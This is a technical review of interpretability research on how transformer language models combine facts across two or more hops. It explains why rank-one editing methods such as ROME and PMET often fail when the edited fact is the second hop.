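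They combined knockout with two other tests, which looked for the bridge entity at the last token with Patchscopes and in the outputs of individual layers. At least one test was positive in 78 to 97 per cent of the correct cases. The first positive result came on average at layer 10.2 in Llama-3-8B and layer 11.9 in Pythia-6.9B. We can't tell from the combined figure how often knockout alone removed the right answer. Knockout also blocks all information from the chosen position, including the song's name, so a lost answer shows that the last token depended on something from that position, but not that it depended on "John Lennon".

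In five of the six models, the first positive result came earlier in failed cases than in correct ones. Biran and colleagues take this as a sign that these models pass information on before they have finished identifying the bridge entity. Part of the gap may be explained by the test, which counted a knockout in correct cases only if it removed the right answer, but in failed cases if it changed the generated text at all.

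### Back-patching

If a model identifies John Lennon too late, its computation may already be past the layers that could have supplied his wife's name. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with a method they call back-patching, which sends a hidden state from a later layer through earlier layers again.

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state at one position after a later layer, for instance layer 20.
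2. Run the same prompt again, and at the same position overwrite the state after an earlier layer, for instance layer 8, with the saved one.
3. Let the model continue from there and generate an answer.

In this example the saved state passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. The weights stay the same, and the researcher doesn't need to know that the bridge entity is Lennon.

Back-patching produced the correct answer in 32 to 66 per cent of the failed cases, depending on the model and position. In all four Llama models, it worked better at the last token than at the end of the first hop. In Llama-3-8B, for example, it corrected 47.2 per cent of failures at the last token and 38.8 per cent at the end of the first hop. Both Pythia models showed the reverse, with Pythia-6.9B at 56.4 per cent for the last token and 66.3 per cent for the end of the first hop.

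These are upper limits, because a case counted as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs, and with that many attempts some answers may be right by luck. Biran and colleagues don't offer the method as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work for each one. All the cases that were already correct stayed correct, but this means little, since each needed only one pair that kept the answer right.

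At the last token of Llama-2-13B, most successful back-patches moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. At the end of the first hop, the best states to move came from the lower layers, where the model identifies the bridge entity, and inserting them near the top never worked. Both patterns suggest that the states were useful but appeared in too late a layer. Back-patching gives a state both more layers to pass through and access to whatever facts the lower layers store, so a repaired answer doesn't show which of the two was missing.

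Vision-language models are a parallel case, in which recognising an entity in an image takes the place of the first hop. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that language models recall facts using early layers at the entity's name and middle-to-late layers at the last token. When the entity appeared in an image, three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, could use only the later site, even though their underlying language models could also use the early one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for images as well.

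### Swapping the bridge entity

Yao and colleagues tested the pathway by changing the bridge entity at the last token. In the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located ...", for example, they replaced the representation of France with that of China. If the later layers look up the currency of whichever country is represented there, the answer should change to the renminbi. The answer changed as predicted for 85.4 per cent of prompts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97.3 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

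They also swapped the relation, replacing "official currency" with "capital", so that the model should answer "Paris". This worked in only 56.2 and 55.4 per cent of cases. The last token therefore seems to hold the relation less completely, or in a form that is harder to replace. Biran and colleagues likewise leave open how the relations enter the computation.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, reached a different conclusion about the last token in Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers. One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They could read the state or country at the city's name from as early as layer 7, and swapping it there changed the answer to match in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. For instance, replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. They could also read the state or country at the last token, but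 found that the model didn't use it there.

In both studies, the model identifies the bridge entity before the last token and uses it, but the findings differ on what happens next. Part of the difference may come from the methods. Zahedi and colleagues changed only the part of a vector that corresponds to the name of the state, while Yao and colleagues used Patchscopes, which copies a whole hidden state and may carry over more than the name of the country. The studies also used different models. In Gemma, the capital may already be partly worked out at "Dallas", or attention may extract it on the way to the last token.

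Shi tested the timing by inserting a state representing the correct bridge entity at the end of the first hop. The state came from a neutral sentence, "This is about", followed by the entity's name. Without it, the models answered 3 to 6 per cent of the test questions correctly. Inserting it in early-to-middle layers (layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B) raised this to 20 to 26 per cent, not far below the 22 to 34 per cent they reached when the question named the entity. Inserting it in late layers didn't help.

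The last token nevertheless keeps drawing on that position over many layers, so the transfer looks gradual. When Shi cut attention to it only from layer 24 onwards, Qwen2.5-7B kept at least 90 per cent of its correct answers, but it lost more of them when the cut began any earlier. So the bridge entity has to be at that position by the middle layers and stay there through most of the remaining ones.

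### Two ways the second hop fails

Yao and colleagues divided failed questions into two groups, based on whether the model could use the same second fact in other questions. Suppose a model can correctly state that Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia and that Moscow is Russia's capital, but can't name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship. In the inconsistent group, the model answers "Moscow" when some other description leads to Russia. In the incorrect group, it fails with every description the researchers tried. They analysed about 1,000 to 1,240 questions per group for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 241 to 275 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they could decode each item.

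| Model and decoded item | Correct | Inconsistent | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: bridge entity, end of first hop | 63.1 | 75.2 | 48.7 |
| Llama: bridge entity, last token | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 |
| Llama: second relation, last token | 66.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 |
| Llama: answer, last token | 56.5 | 22.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen: bridge entity, end of first hop | 71.2 | 74.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen: bridge entity, last token | 52.9 | 63.7 | 18.9 |
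| Qwen: second relation, last token | 75.8 | 75.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen: answer, last token | 71.2 | 39.4 | 25.2 |

In the incorrect group, the bridge entity rarely reaches the last token. When it does in Llama, it appears there at layer 21.1 on average, compared with 13.2 for correct answers. Yao and colleagues call this a propagation failure. They tested this explanation by copying the hidden state from the end of the first hop directly to the last token, which usually fixed more of these cases than back-patching did.

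Transport is probably only part of the problem. In this group, the bridge entity is also harder to decode at the end of the first hop, and the second relation is much harder to decode at the last token. Some of these models may never have formed a clear bridge entity, and a model missing the second relation could not complete the second hop even if the entity arrived.

The inconsistent group is more puzzling, because the bridge entity reaches the last token about as often as it does when the model answers correctly, yet the answer usually fails to appear. Yao and colleagues suggest that the bridge entity's signal is too weak to trigger the second lookup. They expected back-patching to strengthen the signal, and found that it repaired these cases better than copying the state across positions did. The decoding rates don't measure signal strength, so their explanation rests mainly on this result.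 But back-patching would also help if the signal were strong enough and the later layers lacked the fact.

### How often models combine facts in one pass

Models follow this pathway much more for some kinds of fact than for others. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To test the first hop, they used the logit lens to check whether Stevie Wonder's name scored higher with this prompt than with one about a different song. The corresponding name scored higher in up to 71 per cent of prompts for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent for the 70-billion one, where chance is 50 per cent.

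To test the second hop, the researchers nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises this score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They did so in at most 64 per cent of prompts for the smallest model and 61 per cent for the largest, so size didn't help. Both effects occurred together in up to 46 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

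Individual combinations varied widely around these averages. In the 70-billion-parameter model, 12 of the 52 combinations showed both effects in more than 64 per cent of prompts, which Yang and colleagues count as strong evidence. One combination, the national anthem of a country described indirectly, did well in every model, while others showed almost no sign of the pathway. The tests record whether a score rises but not by how much, and they cover one layer at a time, so they can't show how often the pathway determines the final answer.

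*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. It used questions that chain facts from Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", and kept only chains in which the model knew every fact. The models correctly answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of questions with four or more hops.

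The same models did far better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so that the models couldn't rely on memory, and mixed in 16 other chains with the same relations. All three models then answered every two-hop question correctly, and at least 94 per cent of three-hop ones. Evidently they can link two or three facts within one pass, but have difficulty retrieving those facts from the weights while doing so. This matters for editing because a rank-one edit puts the new fact in the weights.

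Smaller models may lack even the ability to link facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model reads three people's birth years, reads that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent accuracy. Most models scored close to that, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 per cent. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage.

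At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions of four or five hops without writing any steps. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped architecture, although OpenAI says it has limited the extent of the looping. A looped transformer sends its hidden states through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Like back-patching, this could let the layers that store the next fact use a bridge entity that was identified late. Looping may partly explain Astra's results, but a comparison with earlier models can't separate its effect from that of better training.

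## Why later layers need their own copy of a fact

An ordinary transformer runs each layer once, in a fixed order, and each layer has its own weights. The model can therefore use a fact for the second hop only if it can retrieve that fact after identifying the bridge entity. If a model stores the name of John Lennon's wife only in its early layers, it can answer a question that names Lennon, but not one where it works out that the person is Lennon only after those layers have run.

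A model can retrieve a fact about an entity only if the fact is stored in a later layer than the one where the model identifies the entity. When the prompt names the entity, the model identifies it early, so the fact can be in almost any later layer. When the prompt only describes the entity, the model may not identify it until layer 8 or 15, and then it can't use a copy of the fact in layer 6. The same fact may be the first hop of another question, where the model must retrieve it early to leave enough layers for the second hop. A model that uses one fact in both roles therefore needs it at two depths. Back-patching avoids this requirement by sending a hidden state from a late layer through the early layers again.

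### Facts that never appear as a second hop

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) arrived at this argument in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They generated a random network of 2,000 entities and 200 relations, with 20 facts about each entity. Every entity and relation was a single token, so a two-hop question was three tokens (an entity and two relations), and the model had to predict the final entity.

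The training data stated each of the 40,000 facts individually. It also included two-hop questions and answers built from only 95 per cent of the facts, the "practised" facts. The other 5 per cent appeared only as individual statements.

When the training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for every practised fact, the model fitted that data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it correctly answered at most 9.2 per cent of new questions that combined practised facts. Accuracy on these questions became almost perfect after roughly 50 times as much training, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. On questions that combined unpractised facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

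Using the logit lens and activation patching, Wang and colleagues found that the layers up to layer 5 retrieved the first fact and the later layers retrieved the second. When the second fact had not served as a second hop in training, the model still identified the bridge entity by layer 5, but the second lookup failed. They concluded that the later layers held a second copy only of facts that had served as second hops in training.

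Storing each fact twice takes less space than memorising every two-hop answer. To memorise every training answer, the model would have to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers. With two copies of each fact, it needs at most 80,000 items. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the more compact solution. But copying a fact that never appears as a second hop saves no space, so weight decay doesn't favour putting a copy in the upper layers.

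When Wang and colleagues trained a model to compare two entities, for instance by age, it looked up both values in parallel in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact. The model learned to compare entities whose values it had seen only as single statements. So transformers can reason with such facts when the lookups don't have to follow one another.

### Testing each hop separately

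Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used nearly the same setup but also tested questions that mixed a practised fact with an unpractised one. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The looped models use the same weights for their lower and upper halves.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Looped, GPT-style | Looped, Llama-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100 | 100 | 100 |
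| Unpractised | Practised | Over 80 | 97 | 99 |
| Practised | Unpractised | About 0 | 97 | 83 |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | About 0 | 84 | 54 |

In the ordinary transformer, an unpractised fact worked as the first hop but not as the second. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question, so the upper layers learn from single statements only to convert that answer into an output. When the researchers cut attention from the relation to the entity in layers 6 to 8, accuracy on single facts hardly changed. But cutting attention to the bridge entity's position in the same layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to almost zero.

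The researchers then added the missing copy of each unpractised fact by feeding layers 6 to 8 the internal states that represent its entity and relation, and training these layers to produce the answer. This training included no two-hop questions about those facts, yet accuracy on the questions that had failed rose substantially. This is the most direct evidence that later layers need their own copy of a fact, because adding the fact to layers that lacked it allowed the model to use it in two-hop questions.

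In a variant of this experiment, the researchers trained the upper four layers on all the facts, using ordinary token vectors as input instead of internal states. Accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent when only the second fact was unpractised, but fell from over 80 to about 6 per cent when only the first was. Adding knowledge to later layers can therefore damage what those layers already do.

### Running the same layers twice

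If the problem is that early and late layers have separate weights, sharing the weights should help. Wang and colleagues gave the first four and last four layers of their model the same weights, and it learned to combine facts it had not practised combining, though much more slowly than those it had.

Looping also lets a model do more computation with the same number of weights, which might explain the improvement. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. A four-layer transformer failed completely on unpractised facts when it ran its layers once, but made progress when it ran them twice. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as the four layers run twice, but it stayed at zero, so the benefit comes from reusing the weights.

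Sharing weights may also help because the looped model represents the bridge entity in a form that its early layers can read. Zhang and colleagues compared the state of the bridge entity at layer 5 with the state that the entity's own name produces at layer 1. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.81 in the looped model and about 0 in the ordinary one. The result doesn't show how much this form helps compared with having access to the early facts on the second pass.

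Looping doesn't always work this well. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that a looped transformer's accuracy remained far from perfect, especially on unpractised facts. This may be partly because the model's training data had only 2 two-hop examples per practised fact, compared with 7.2 in the earlier studies.

### How the need for training data grows

Language models need many training examples to learn to combine facts, even facts they have been trained on. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The table gives the smallest number of training questions they tried that produced at least 80 per cent accuracy on new questions.

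| Hops | 250 entities, 10 relations | 500 entities, 20 relations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 2,000,000 |

The number of possible relation sequences seems to cause this growth. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 questions were enough for four hops in the larger dataset. Teaching easier questions first also reduced the number of questions needed for four hops, from 2 million to 100,000, not counting the easier ones.

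Patching experiments on a four-hop model showed that it found the entities in order, with later hops in higher layers. Yao, Du and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k hops:

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here p is the number of bits per value, d the width of the model and H the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that attention doesn't depend on which entity the question names, and the bound holds only for some sets of relations. The bound is also very weak. For the smallest GPT-2 (d = 768, H = 12) with 16-bit values, it would require a second layer only for questions with more than about 1.2 million hops. The case for separate copies therefore rests on the training experiments, not on this theorem.

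### When the bridge entity has the wrong form

A fact in a late layer is useful only if the bridge entity reaches that layer in a form that can retrieve the fact. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, argue that models trained on separate facts may never learn to produce that form. Such a model learns to produce the bridge entity as an answer and, separately, to read it as part of a question, but nothing in training makes the two representations alike. When they inserted the state produced by the first hop as the subject of the second, their model failed completely.

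To fix this, they added training examples in which the model reads b and repeats it. The model saw no two-hop questions in training, but it now answered nearly all of them correctly when the data had one first-hop relation. Accuracy fell as they increased the number of first-hop relations to nine.

A one-layer model improved in the same way, which complicates the two-copies argument because that model has no later layer to hold a second copy. Lin and colleagues show that training on the repetition examples created a direct association between the first entity and the final answer, so the model never had to look up one fact after the other. Two-hop success in a small model therefore doesn't prove that the model holds facts at two depths. The mismatch is probably less severe in pretrained language models, which can already repeat a word they have read.

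### Teaching new facts to pretrained models

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested the role of depth in OLMo-7b, a pretrained model with 32 layers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned it on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and asked which language people speak in John Doe's city, so the new fact was the first hop. In the other, they fine-tuned it on facts such as "John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo" and asked who is the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple, so the new fact was the second hop, as in the Barcelona prompt.

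The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with some layers frozen, so training could not change their weights. The table shows the correct answer's average rank among the possible answers, where 0 is best.

| Frozen layers | New fact as first hop | New fact as second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

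With either group of layers frozen, the model still recalled the new facts perfectly when asked directly, so direct questions can't show whether a fact is stored where the model can use it as a second hop. Ordinary fine-tuning changed both early and late layers and allowed both uses to some extent. Feng and colleagues conclude that an editor should change a fact throughout the model. However, they measured ranks, and a good average rank doesn't mean the model would usually answer correctly.

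*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* provides the main evidence that storing facts at the right depth is not enough for two-hop reasoning. If each fact sat in one random layer, two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so a model held back only by layer order should get around 50 per cent of questions right. But models fine-tuned on two invented facts did no better than chance. The researchers then enforced the order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts (who is married to whom) and only layers 12 to 24 on the second (where the spouse was born). Finally, they trained all layers on two-hop questions about other people in the dataset, but accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at chance.

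The researchers suspect the same mismatch that Lin and colleagues describe, in which the model's representation of the spouse as an answer doesn't work as the input to another lookup. When the second fact came from pretraining, such as who created the programming language Scala, Llama answered about 20 per cent of two-hop questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent when asked for the second fact alone. The two-copies argument fits this result, since pretraining may already have put facts about Scala in the later layers, but it doesn't explain why accuracy was still so far below 65 per cent.

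### From training a fact to editing one

ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J no higher than layer 8, and neither trains the model on questions that use the new fact as a second hop, so neither adds a copy of the fact to later layers. If the model identifies Spain only after layer 8, the edited weights have already run at that position. This follows from the order of the layers, regardless of the model's size or how it learned its facts.

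In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the small models had no copy of an unpractised fact in their upper layers. But a pretrained model may well have an upper-layer copy of the fact that Madrid is Spain's capital, and an edit to the early layers leaves that copy intact. We should then expect the model to answer "Madrid" rather than guess at random.

An early layer is the right place for a first-hop edit, because the model needs "Hartford" early enough to look up the mayor. Zhang and colleagues' small model could use an unpractised first fact, but only once its representation of the bridge entity matched the one that practised facts produced. A rank-one edit includes no training that would produce this match. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) likewise describes grokking as integrating memorised facts into a reasoning path the model already has. If that is right, a model can have a working path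 for two-hop questions and still be unable to use a newly written fact in it.

The clean division at layer 5 probably doesn't hold in pretrained models. The small models learned random facts in a fixed format, and the researchers chose which facts appeared in two-hop questions. Ordinary text mentions some facts in many contexts and others in very few, so a pretrained model may store a well-known fact at several depths and an obscure fact at only one. Feng and colleagues' fine-tuned model shows that the total failure on unpractised facts doesn't carry over either. An editor therefore can't infer from the small models which layers of GPT-J or Llama need the second copy, or whether one more copy would be enough.

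## Why an edit is missed when the fact is the second hop

When the edited fact is the second hop, the prompt describes the fact's subject instead of naming it, so the edited layers may never receive that subject's key. Suppose a researcher uses PMET to change Spain's capital to Hartford in GPT-J, which edits layers 3 to 8. When the model reads the prompt about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located, those layers produce a key for "Barcelona". This key has little in common with the key for "Spain", so the layers return almost the same output as before the edit. The model works out that the country is Spain at "located", and later, unedited layers look up "Madrid" at "is".

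The timing at "located" is less clear because some models identify the bridge entity in their early layers, so "Spain" may appear there while the edited layers are still running. But the vector at "located" also contains information about that word and the rest of the phrase, so it may not produce the same key as the name "Spain". An edit can miss a second-hop question because the edited layers run before the bridge entity appears, or because no position in the prompt produces a matching key.

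### When the bridge entity appears in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues, whose paper supplied the Barcelona example, looked for this sequence in the unedited GPT-J. They selected single-hop and two-hop prompts from MQuAKE that the model could complete without worked examples, and applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer. If p_l(j) is the probability of token j at layer l, they rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

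$$\text{Info}_l(j) = \frac{p_l(j) - \min_{l'} p_{l'}(j)}{\max_{l'} p_{l'}(j) - \min_{l'} p_{l'}(j)}$$

In two-hop prompts, the bridge entity was most visible at the last token in layers 15 to 17, at least seven layers after the last layer that PMET edits. The answer was most visible in layers 21 to 23.

In single-hop prompts, the answer peaked at the same layers, but the subject became prominent only after layer 24 and peaked at layer 27. Zhang and colleagues infer that when the prompt names the subject, the model doesn't need to gather information about it at the last token. This would explain why an old fact in the deep layers doesn't change direct answers, since nothing at the last token triggers its retrieval there.

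The rescaling shows when a token's probability peaks but not how high the peak is. A probability that rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 produces the same curve as one that rises from 0.01 to 0.9, if both rise at the same layers. The bridge entity's peak could therefore be very small.

The contrast with single-hop prompts also doesn't hold in every model. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of analysis on LLaMA-2-7B in *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*. As in GPT-J, the bridge entity peaked before the answer in two-hop prompts. But when the prompt named the entity, it also appeared before the answer at the last token in the middle layers. If this were enough to make the later layers retrieve the old fact, edits to early layers should often fail on direct prompts too. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that after PMET edits to LLaMA-2-7B, the new object was more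 probable than the old one on 87.8 per cent of direct prompts. So the entity's appearance alone doesn't show that the later layers use it.

### Removing the bridge entity at the last token

Li and colleagues devised a test that suppresses the bridge entity in a hidden state and measures the effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues applied it to GPT-J.

In the logit lens, the score of token j is the dot product of its unembedding vector u_j and the hidden state h. To suppress "Spain", the researchers lower its score s_j to s_min, the lowest score of any token in the vocabulary. The smallest change to h that does this is

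$$h^* = h - \frac{s_j - s_{\min}}{\|u_j\|^2}\,u_j$$

Ideally, no other token's score would change. This is impossible in general because GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in a hidden state, so the tokens' vectors must overlap. The score of another token k changes by

$$-(s_j - s_{\min})\,\frac{u_k \cdot u_j}{\|u_j\|^2}$$

If the fraction is 0.3 for "Madrid", for example, lowering the score of "Spain" by 20 points also lowers the score of "Madrid" by 6. The answer would then become less likely even if the model never used "Spain" to find it. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by adding back just enough of the answer's vector to restore its probability at the layer they changed. They then run the remaining layers and measure how far the answer's probability has fallen after the last one.

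Suppressing the bridge entity at layers 17 to 19, just after the entity's peak, lowered the answer's probability. Suppressing a randomly chosen token had no clear effect at any layer. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-2-7B and OpenAlpaca-3B, with effects at layers 15 to 20. So in all three models, the later layers use information about the bridge entity at the last token.

In single-hop prompts, suppressing the subject had no significant effect on GPT-J's answer. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the subject was barely visible at the last token until after the answer had peaked, so the test had little to remove. The test also removes only the part of the hidden state that resembles the entity's output vector, so any other representation of Spain would remain.

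### Which component looks up the second fact

Editing the second copy of a fact requires knowing which weights supply it, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on MLP layers at the last token. Suppressing the bridge entity in the MLP outputs at layers 17 to 21 lowered the answer's probability in two-hop prompts. In single-hop prompts, only the input layer showed a noticeable effect. A similar test on LLaMA-2-7B also pointed to deeper MLP layers in two-hop prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the second fact from these layers.

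This test is less convincing than the one on hidden states because they read the answer's probability from the output of the MLP layer they had changed, not from the end of the model. If they changed the layer's output and then read that same output, any drop would reflect only the overlap between the vectors for "Spain" and "Madrid", because no computation took place in between. The main text describes a change to the MLP output, but the caption for the single-hop version refers to the MLP input. Changing the input would test whether the layer uses "Spain" to promote "Madrid", but it still wouldn't show how much that layer contributes to the final answer.

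Biran and colleagues' results offer some independent support: MLP outputs at the last token promoted the predicted word more often than attention outputs did. Li and colleagues' results point more towards attention. On two-hop questions that a model had got wrong, they replaced one component's output with that component's output on a prompt naming the bridge entity. The correct answer gained most when they replaced the attention output at the last token in layer 18 or 19.

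Attention might matter in this experiment because it delivers a clear representation of the bridge entity, which MLP layers then use to find the answer. It might instead bring the answer itself from an earlier position, in which case editing MLP layers at the last token would leave one source of the old answer in place. Neither experiment rules out the second possibility.

### The same method on the first and second hop

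If the layer explanation is right, an edit to the shallow layers should work when the edited fact comes first in a two-hop question and fail when it comes second, whichever component does the lookup. Zhang and colleagues tested this by applying PMET to layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J and asking roughly 300 questions of each kind, each both as an ordinary question and in cloze form, as an unfinished sentence. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

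| Format and model | Edited fact is first hop | Edited fact is second hop |
|---|---|---|
| Question, before editing | 50.6 | 41.7 |
| Question, after PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Cloze, before editing | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Cloze, after PMET | 43.4 | 4.6 |

The rows before editing show accuracy on the original answers, and the rows after PMET show accuracy on the new ones. The two sets of questions were similarly difficult for the unedited model, so difficulty can't explain the gap between 64.3 and 2.9 per cent. A weak editing method can't explain it either, because the first column shows that GPT-J could use PMET's edits in a two-hop question when the prompt named the edited subject.

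Oddly, accuracy on first-hop edits is higher after editing than before. The correct answers change with the edit, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that editing improved the model's reasoning. The new chains may lead to answers that are better known or easier to guess, or the edit may make the new bridge entity unusually prominent.

A score of 2.9 per cent doesn't show whether the model kept its old answers or the edit disrupted its reasoning. Another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments helps here, because it counts both old and new answers across 3,000 MQuAKE questions with two to four hops. They grouped the questions roughly by whether the edits fell at the start, middle or end of the chain. These are the results for direct answers:

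| Position of edits | Old answer, before editing | Old answer, after PMET | New answer, before editing | New answer, after PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of chain (1,824 questions) | 38.4% | 23.6% | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| End of chain (786 questions) | 44.3% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 6.5% |

After PMET edits to facts at the end of the chain, GPT-J gave the old answer almost as often as before. It was also no more likely to give the new answer, which the unedited model already produced 7.0 per cent of the time, presumably by guessing. We would expect this if the later layers still hold their own copy of the old fact.

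One result from the same experiment fits the explanation less well. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the edited model to write out its steps, it gave the old answer to 43.2 per cent of the questions with edits at the end of the chain and the new answer to 11.9 per cent. Layer order should no longer be a problem once the model has written out "Spain". These totals don't show whether the model wrote the right intermediate steps, but the low share of new answers suggests that other problems also keep the edited fact out of the answer.

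### The same gap in newer models

The gap isn't specific to PMET or GPT-J. Shi edited three newer models with AlphaEdit, which also writes facts into early MLP layers, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave it in either question or cloze form. Accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Edited hop | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 58 | 30 | 39 |
| Second only | 9 | 6 | 12 |
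| Both | 10 | 2 | 2 |

When a researcher edits both hops, the first edit can lead the model to the new bridge entity, but the model must use the second edit although the prompt doesn't name that entity. Accuracy was about as low as when only the second fact was edited, or lower. The first row comes from few questions (59 for Qwen2.5-7B and 23 for Llama-3-8B), but Shi also tested 213 questions in which an edited fact leads to an unedited one. AlphaEdit scored 46 to 53 per cent on these, slightly below the unedited models' scores on the original chains.

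Shi's explanation is that AlphaEdit ties the edit to the subject's name. This is also why the method rarely affects other facts. Models retained 93 to 99 per cent of their facts that involved the same relation but a different subject. The same selectivity leaves the capital of Portugal unchanged and keeps the edit from acting on "the country where Barcelona is located".

Fine-tuning did well on questions that end in the newly written object. Shi's version changed attention and MLP weights in every layer, so it could have updated later copies of the fact. But only 26 to 42 per cent of the facts about other subjects survived. A model that has started to answer "Hartford" for many countries will get the Barcelona question right even if it never identifies Spain, so the high score is poor evidence that fine-tuning puts the fact where the model retrieves it for the second hop.

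Both locate-then-edit comparisons show that an edit usually fails when the prompt doesn't name the subject of the edited fact. An edit keyed to a name in the early layers is both too early and poorly matched to a description, so the comparisons don't show which problem causes the failure. To find out, a researcher has to change the depth of the edit and keep everything else the same.

### Moving the edit to a deeper layer

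He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, did this with ROME in GPT-J. They wrote each fact into a single layer and compared results for different layers. In one example, the edit moves the Burj Khalifa from the United Arab Emirates to Spain, and the question is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model has to identify the building before it can use the edit.

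They used 240 questions in which the edited fact was the first hop and 359 in which it was the second. Each prompt began with several questions and short answers, to encourage the model to answer without writing out its steps. They also asked the model for the edited fact on its own, worded differently from the edit prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Edited layer | First-hop edit: fact alone | First-hop edit: two-hop question | Second-hop edit: fact alone | Second-hop edit: two-hop question |
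|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |

Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers accuracy on first-hop edits from 28.3 to 3.3 per cent and raises accuracy on second-hop edits from 3.9 to 10.0 per cent. The layer explanation predicts both trends. When the first fact is in layer 20, few layers remain for the second lookup. A second fact is more likely to be used there, because GPT-J has usually identified the bridge entity before that layer.

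But the improvement on second-hop edits is small, from 14 correct answers to 36 out of 359. If the depth of the edit were the only problem, we would expect editing a layer beyond the bridge entity's peak to produce many more correct answers.

### Why deeper edits gain so little

The edit is missed partly because the model becomes much worse at recalling the edited fact. For second-hop edits, recall of the reworded fact fell from 79.7 per cent at layer 5 to 28.1 per cent at layer 20. If a model can't state that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain when a question names the building, it is unlikely to do so when a question only describes it.

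ROME can still write the fact into layer 20, but the edit carries over less well to other wordings than an edit to layer 5. In a separate test on 100 facts from CounterFact, He and colleagues found that the new object was more probable than the old one on 94 per cent of the edit prompts after an edit to layer 20, and on 100 per cent after an edit to layer 5. On reworded prompts, the figures were 73.0 and 99.5 per cent.

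He and colleagues attribute this to the subject's key. For the first 500 MQuAKE instances, they computed the key at the subject token in the original edit prompt and in a reworded version. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. At an early layer, the vector at "Spain" mostly reflects the name. Attention in each later layer adds more information from the preceding words, so "The capital of Spain" and "What is the name of the capital city of Spain" produce increasingly different keys.

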